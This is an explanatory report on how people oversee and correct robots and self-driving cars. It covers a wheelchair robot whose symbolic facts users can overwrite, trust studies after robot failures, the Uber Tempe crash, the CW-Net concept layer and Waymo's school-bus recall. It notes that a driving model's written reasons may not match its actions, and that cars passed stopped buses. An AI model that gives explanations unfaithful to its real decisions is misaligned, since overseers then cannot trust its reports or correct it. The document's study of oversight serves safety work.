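The user can then disagree. For example, if the robot refuses to put something in the microwave because its records list the door as closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!" The language model translates this into a fact that overwrites the old one, which makes the blocked action available.

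If the robot has overlooked an object, a vision-language model first searches the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't work, the user can steer the gripper to the object, and the robot adds the object to its records at that position.

The researchers tested the explanations on 40 situations, three times each. The answers were correct in all cases where the robot had failed to locate an object, in 79% of cases with an unmet precondition, and in 78% of cases that called for advice on recovery. Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from odd names in the robot's records, such as `ikea_bagganas` for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. With a glossary of such terms, accuracy on preconditions rose to 92%.

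One of the researchers and a language model judged the answers, and the experimenters operated the robot. Besch and colleagues left a user study for future work. Their results therefore show that the system can usually describe its records correctly, but not that people can use those descriptions to correct the system.

The method makes good use of a symbolic model because the user's correction takes effect immediately and without retraining, as an added precondition does. A VLA has no comparable record for the user to overwrite.

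But the conversation starts when the robot can't do something the user wants. In the example of the full glass, the false fact `(empty glass)` makes the action available, so the robot doesn't refuse and the user may discover the problem only when water spills on the floor. The robot also accepts what the user says about a precondition without checking it. If the user mistakenly says that a closed microwave is open, the correction puts a false fact into the model, and the arm may push a plate against the door.

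### The person does act

A person who can stop a robot may trust it too much to try. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) studied people's trust in a robot after repeated failures. Each of 54 people solved six puzzles with a physical robot, taking turns to place pieces. In three of the puzzles, the researchers made the robot freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or fail to pick one up because its gripper didn't close fully.

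After one failure, the robot carried on without comment. After another, it apologised and said only that something might have gone wrong. After a third, it apologised, explained the fault, and corrected a misplaced piece or a failed grasp. The researchers asked people to rate the robot's trustworthiness and intelligence after each failure, but did not test whether people had identified the error.

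When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it significantly more if it apologized than if it said nothing, even when the apology was vague and didn't identify the error. An apology with a full explanation and a correction did not raise trust significantly more than the vague one, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. After the robot froze, neither kind of apology made a significant difference to trust.

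Other experiments found only a weak connection between trust and reliability. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), trust did not differ significantly between a reliable robot and one that made a mistake but communicated expressively about it. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that people trusted a robot more after working with it, with no significant difference between low and high error rates. That experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

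Evacuation experiments are better evidence of what people would do than trust ratings are. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes earlier work by the same researchers in which people followed a robot's guidance in an emergency even when the robot was faulty. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites such blind following as a reason for robots to stay out of people's way during evacuations instead of leading them. The people in the earlier work were looking for an exit and had not been assigned to supervise the robot, and they may have had no better information than it did. Still, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that people will override a robot once they have reason to doubt it.

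A readable explanation could make this worse. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and were less likely to reject its wrong advice. No experiment described here repeats that test with a robot's plan.

### A comparison that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have compared people overseeing a symbolic robot with people overseeing a neural one on the same supervisory task. Some studies match part of this design.

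*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) tested 34 people on the same task with three models for driving a simulated car: a decision tree, the same kind of rules written as text, and a neural network. Participants received each model's inputs and had to calculate its acceleration and lane change. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05), and faster with either the tree or the text than with the network (p < 0.001). This directly tests what Lipton calls simulatability. But a supervisor doesn't calculate a car's next move by hand, and participants didn't have to notice or correct driving errors.

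*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared readable and black-box partners in a cooking game with 50 people. The readable partners followed decision trees, which some participants could edit between rounds. Teams did better with trees they could edit than with trees they couldn't, and better still with a black-box partner. The researchers found black-box partners easier to train, so the difference may reflect the partners' skill as well as their readability. All of these teams did worse than a simple handwritten strategy for cooperating. Participants shared the cooking with their partners rather than supervising them to catch mistakes.

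In *Assistron* (2026), people used voice and a joystick to guide a VLA-controlled robot as it rearranged objects. They had to give active input 56.5% of the time, about half as much as with the joystick alone. The study measured how much help the robot needed but did not compare it with a robot that used a symbolic planning model.

A fair experiment would give two groups of people the same arm, tasks, camera images and stop button. One group would see a planner's steps and starting facts, and the other would see a VLA's subtasks or reasoning chain. The two systems would need similar success rates, so that people didn't simply prefer the better one. The experiment would also need several kinds of error, because a plan can expose a misread goal but not a weak grasp, as TiPToP's failures showed. Some participants would have a second task, as Spot's supervisors did. Researchers could then count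 how many spills people prevented and how often they stopped a robot that was doing nothing wrong, and check whether the same error happened again after people corrected it.

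## Self-driving cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and learned driving

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to monitor it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed public account of what the car detected, predicted and did.

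### The last six seconds

Uber's software worked in named stages. It detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, and changed the car's speed or path if a collision was likely.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would usually continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

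| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 m) ahead; the car is doing 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
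| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | It is too late to steer around her; a one-second block on braking begins |
| 1 | | | The driver looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The block ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
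| 0.02 | | | The driver turns the wheel; the car is doing 39 mph |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Calculating a walking speed requires at least two positions, and each new label left the software with one. Herzberg was crossing from left to right, but the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

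Uber had added the one-second block to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over, but the car did not alert her. After the block, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

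Removing the block alone would probably have made little difference. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s², so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and the car was only 1.2 seconds from Herzberg. By a rough calculation from these limits, braking immediately would have slowed the car from 43 mph to about 35 mph. The faulty predictions did more harm because the car lost more than four seconds in which moderate braking would have been enough.

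### What investigators could find

Uber gave the NTSB the labels, predicted paths and planned actions, along with a playback of the sensor data. Investigators could use these to trace the wrong prediction to specific design choices, and Uber then changed each one. The new software allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and braked without the one-second block, even if braking could only soften the impact. Uber also quadrupled the rate at which braking could increase. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

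This is good evidence that named intermediate steps help people find and correct the causes of a crash. However, Uber ran the simulation itself and tested several changes together, so the results don't show which changes were necessary. The records show which labels the software gave Herzberg and how each affected its predictions, but not what in the sensor data made it switch between them. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label partly to a design that did not account for jaywalking, and elsewhere notes that identifying objects is difficult for any such system.

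Uber did not correct the fault before the crash, even though the software's design was traceable. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company trained drivers to watch for them, but it had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan that might have led someone to ask how the software handled jaywalkers.

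A simpler safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking, might have saved Herzberg even if no one understood the main software. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with this braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation was based on perfectly working sensors.

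### What the safety driver could have done

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times.

The operator could not use the software's object labels during the drive. A tablet showed her the route and the car's movement, but the NTSB describes no display of labels or predicted paths, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

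The NTSB estimates, though, that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. In a later test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

An attentive driver would therefore have needed only to look at the road. A screen of changing labels might have given her another reason to look away. An alarm triggered by those changes is more promising, since it could have sounded about three seconds earlier than the real one. But if labels often changed like this in harmless situations, drivers would soon have learned to ignore the alarm.

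The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and that Uber's poor oversight contributed. In autumn 2017, the company reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

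### Logs from a learned planner

Uber's software produced a label and a predicted path for each object because engineers had built it to do those tasks separately. An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking. Its log can contain the sensor recordings, the network's output and the car's movements, but it has no entry such as "bicycle, stationary" unless the developers add one.

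Investigators can still learn a lot from such a log if the company has kept the exact version of the network. They can rerun the recorded moment with the bicycle removed from the images and check whether the planned path changes. They can also record the network's activations and use patching to test which ones affect the path. If the network starts from random noise, as in flow matching, they need the original noise to reproduce its output.

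If a car driven by an end-to-end neural network had caused the Tempe crash, tests might have shown that its path hardly depended on the pedestrian, but the log would not have shown that the system had discarded her earlier positions. Investigators would have had to form their own hypotheses and test them one at a time. They would also have depended more on the company, because replaying a decision requires its network and the computers to run it.

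Some developers divide a learned planner into parts with recognisable outputs. Motional, which develops robotaxis, describes a planner in which a scene encoder turns the surroundings into numbers, a generator proposes paths and a ranker compares them. If Motional logs the proposals and their rankings, an engineer can see whether the generator failed to propose a safe path or the ranker rejected one. The engineer may still be unable to tell why the network ranked the paths as it did.

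The network could also write its reasons in words. In September 2026, Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, a dataset of unusual traffic situations for training end-to-end systems to reason this way. However, the tests of Alpamayo showed that a driving model's written reasons may not match its path.

### CW-Net: decisions that pass through concepts

Researchers at MIT and Motional tried to make the explanation part of the decision. They published their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in September 2026. It gives a learned planner a layer of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

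The original planner learned from human driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule, or reward, that would make the drivers' choices score well. Its last layer, *R*, calculates a score from the network's internal numbers, *h*. CW-Net replaces that layer with two others. A classifier, *C*, first converts the internal numbers into concepts, and a new layer, *R′*, then calculates the score from the concepts:

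Original: score = R(h)

CW-Net: score = R′(C(h))

The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained the two new layers together, so that the classifier recognised types of driving situation and the score led to the right driving decisions. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

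The new scoring layer receives only the concepts, so the rest of the network can influence the score only through them. This comes close to meeting Foutter and colleagues' definition of faithful reasoning. Adding the concepts had little effect on performance. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference of less than 1% in driving capability from leading planners.

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test car that had an experienced safety driver and ran an earlier, experimental planner with known weaknesses. On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

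In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner was not responding to the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system had stopped the car. Tomov reports that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing this. Someone watching only the car's movements could not have known whether the planner had chosen to stop or the emergency system had corrected its mistake.

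The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. Participants predicted the car's behaviour significantly better with CW-Net's explanations. These results support using concepts to predict the car's behaviour, and the track tests show that concepts can help people find its causes. Neither the studies nor the tests show how often people would intervene in time.

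Faithful concepts can also be incomplete. The display showed that the planner had registered a vehicle that wasn't there, but not why. If the classifier passes on graded values rather than a plain yes or no, those values may carry information that the concept's name doesn't suggest, because training also rewards the classifier for helping the planner drive well. The explanations apply to the planner with the new layers, so they describe the original only to the extent that the two make decisions in the same way.

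### Waymo's school-bus recall

Once developers find a fault, they can send a correction to thousands of cars remotely. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did this in November 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta involving a Waymo car with no safety driver. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

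NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own explanation. The cars' software had for some time included a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on.

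The fault therefore arose from an existing feature combined with a new prediction method. Waymo does not say in the filing whether written rules or trained networks produced the prediction or the decision to move, so its account does not show which kind of software is safer.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident caused by the fault |
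| October | Engineers identify the fault and develop a correction |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

After the update, the cars no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also improved their behaviour around the buses in other ways. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

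But cars continued to pass school buses. The Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 incidents by the time of the recall. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December, which a missing update can't explain because Waymo had finished the update two weeks earlier.

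#### A wrong answer from a person

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case in Austin. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

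The question was easy to read, and because the car had already stopped, the assistant did not need to react quickly to prevent an accident. The wrong answer led to a worse outcome than if the car had kept waiting. Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot has a similar weakness. A safer design might require stronger evidence for an answer that lets the car move than for one that keeps it stopped.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the car queried the assistant or what the assistant could see. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause. But the sequence of events differs from the one in Waymo's recall filing, so correcting the original fault would not necessarily have prevented this violation.

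#### Whether the correction worked

In November 2026, the regulator opened a new investigation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That shows that the update did not end the violations, but it may still have had some effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the update, and the period afterwards was nearly a year, so more incidents could have occurred after the update even if the rate per mile had fallen. To compare the rates, investigators would need to know, for each period, how many incidents occurred and how often the cars encountered stopped school buses.

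Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the...*, 2026). This may reflect a real improvement, but some violations don't lead to citations, including the first incident in Waymo's own recall chronology.

When a correction isn't ready or may not work, a company can limit where its cars drive. Waymo did this after some of its cars entered freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the cars prioritising hazards wrongly, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it was still developing the software correction, according to a separate NHTSA notice. The Austin school district had similarly asked that Waymo stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.
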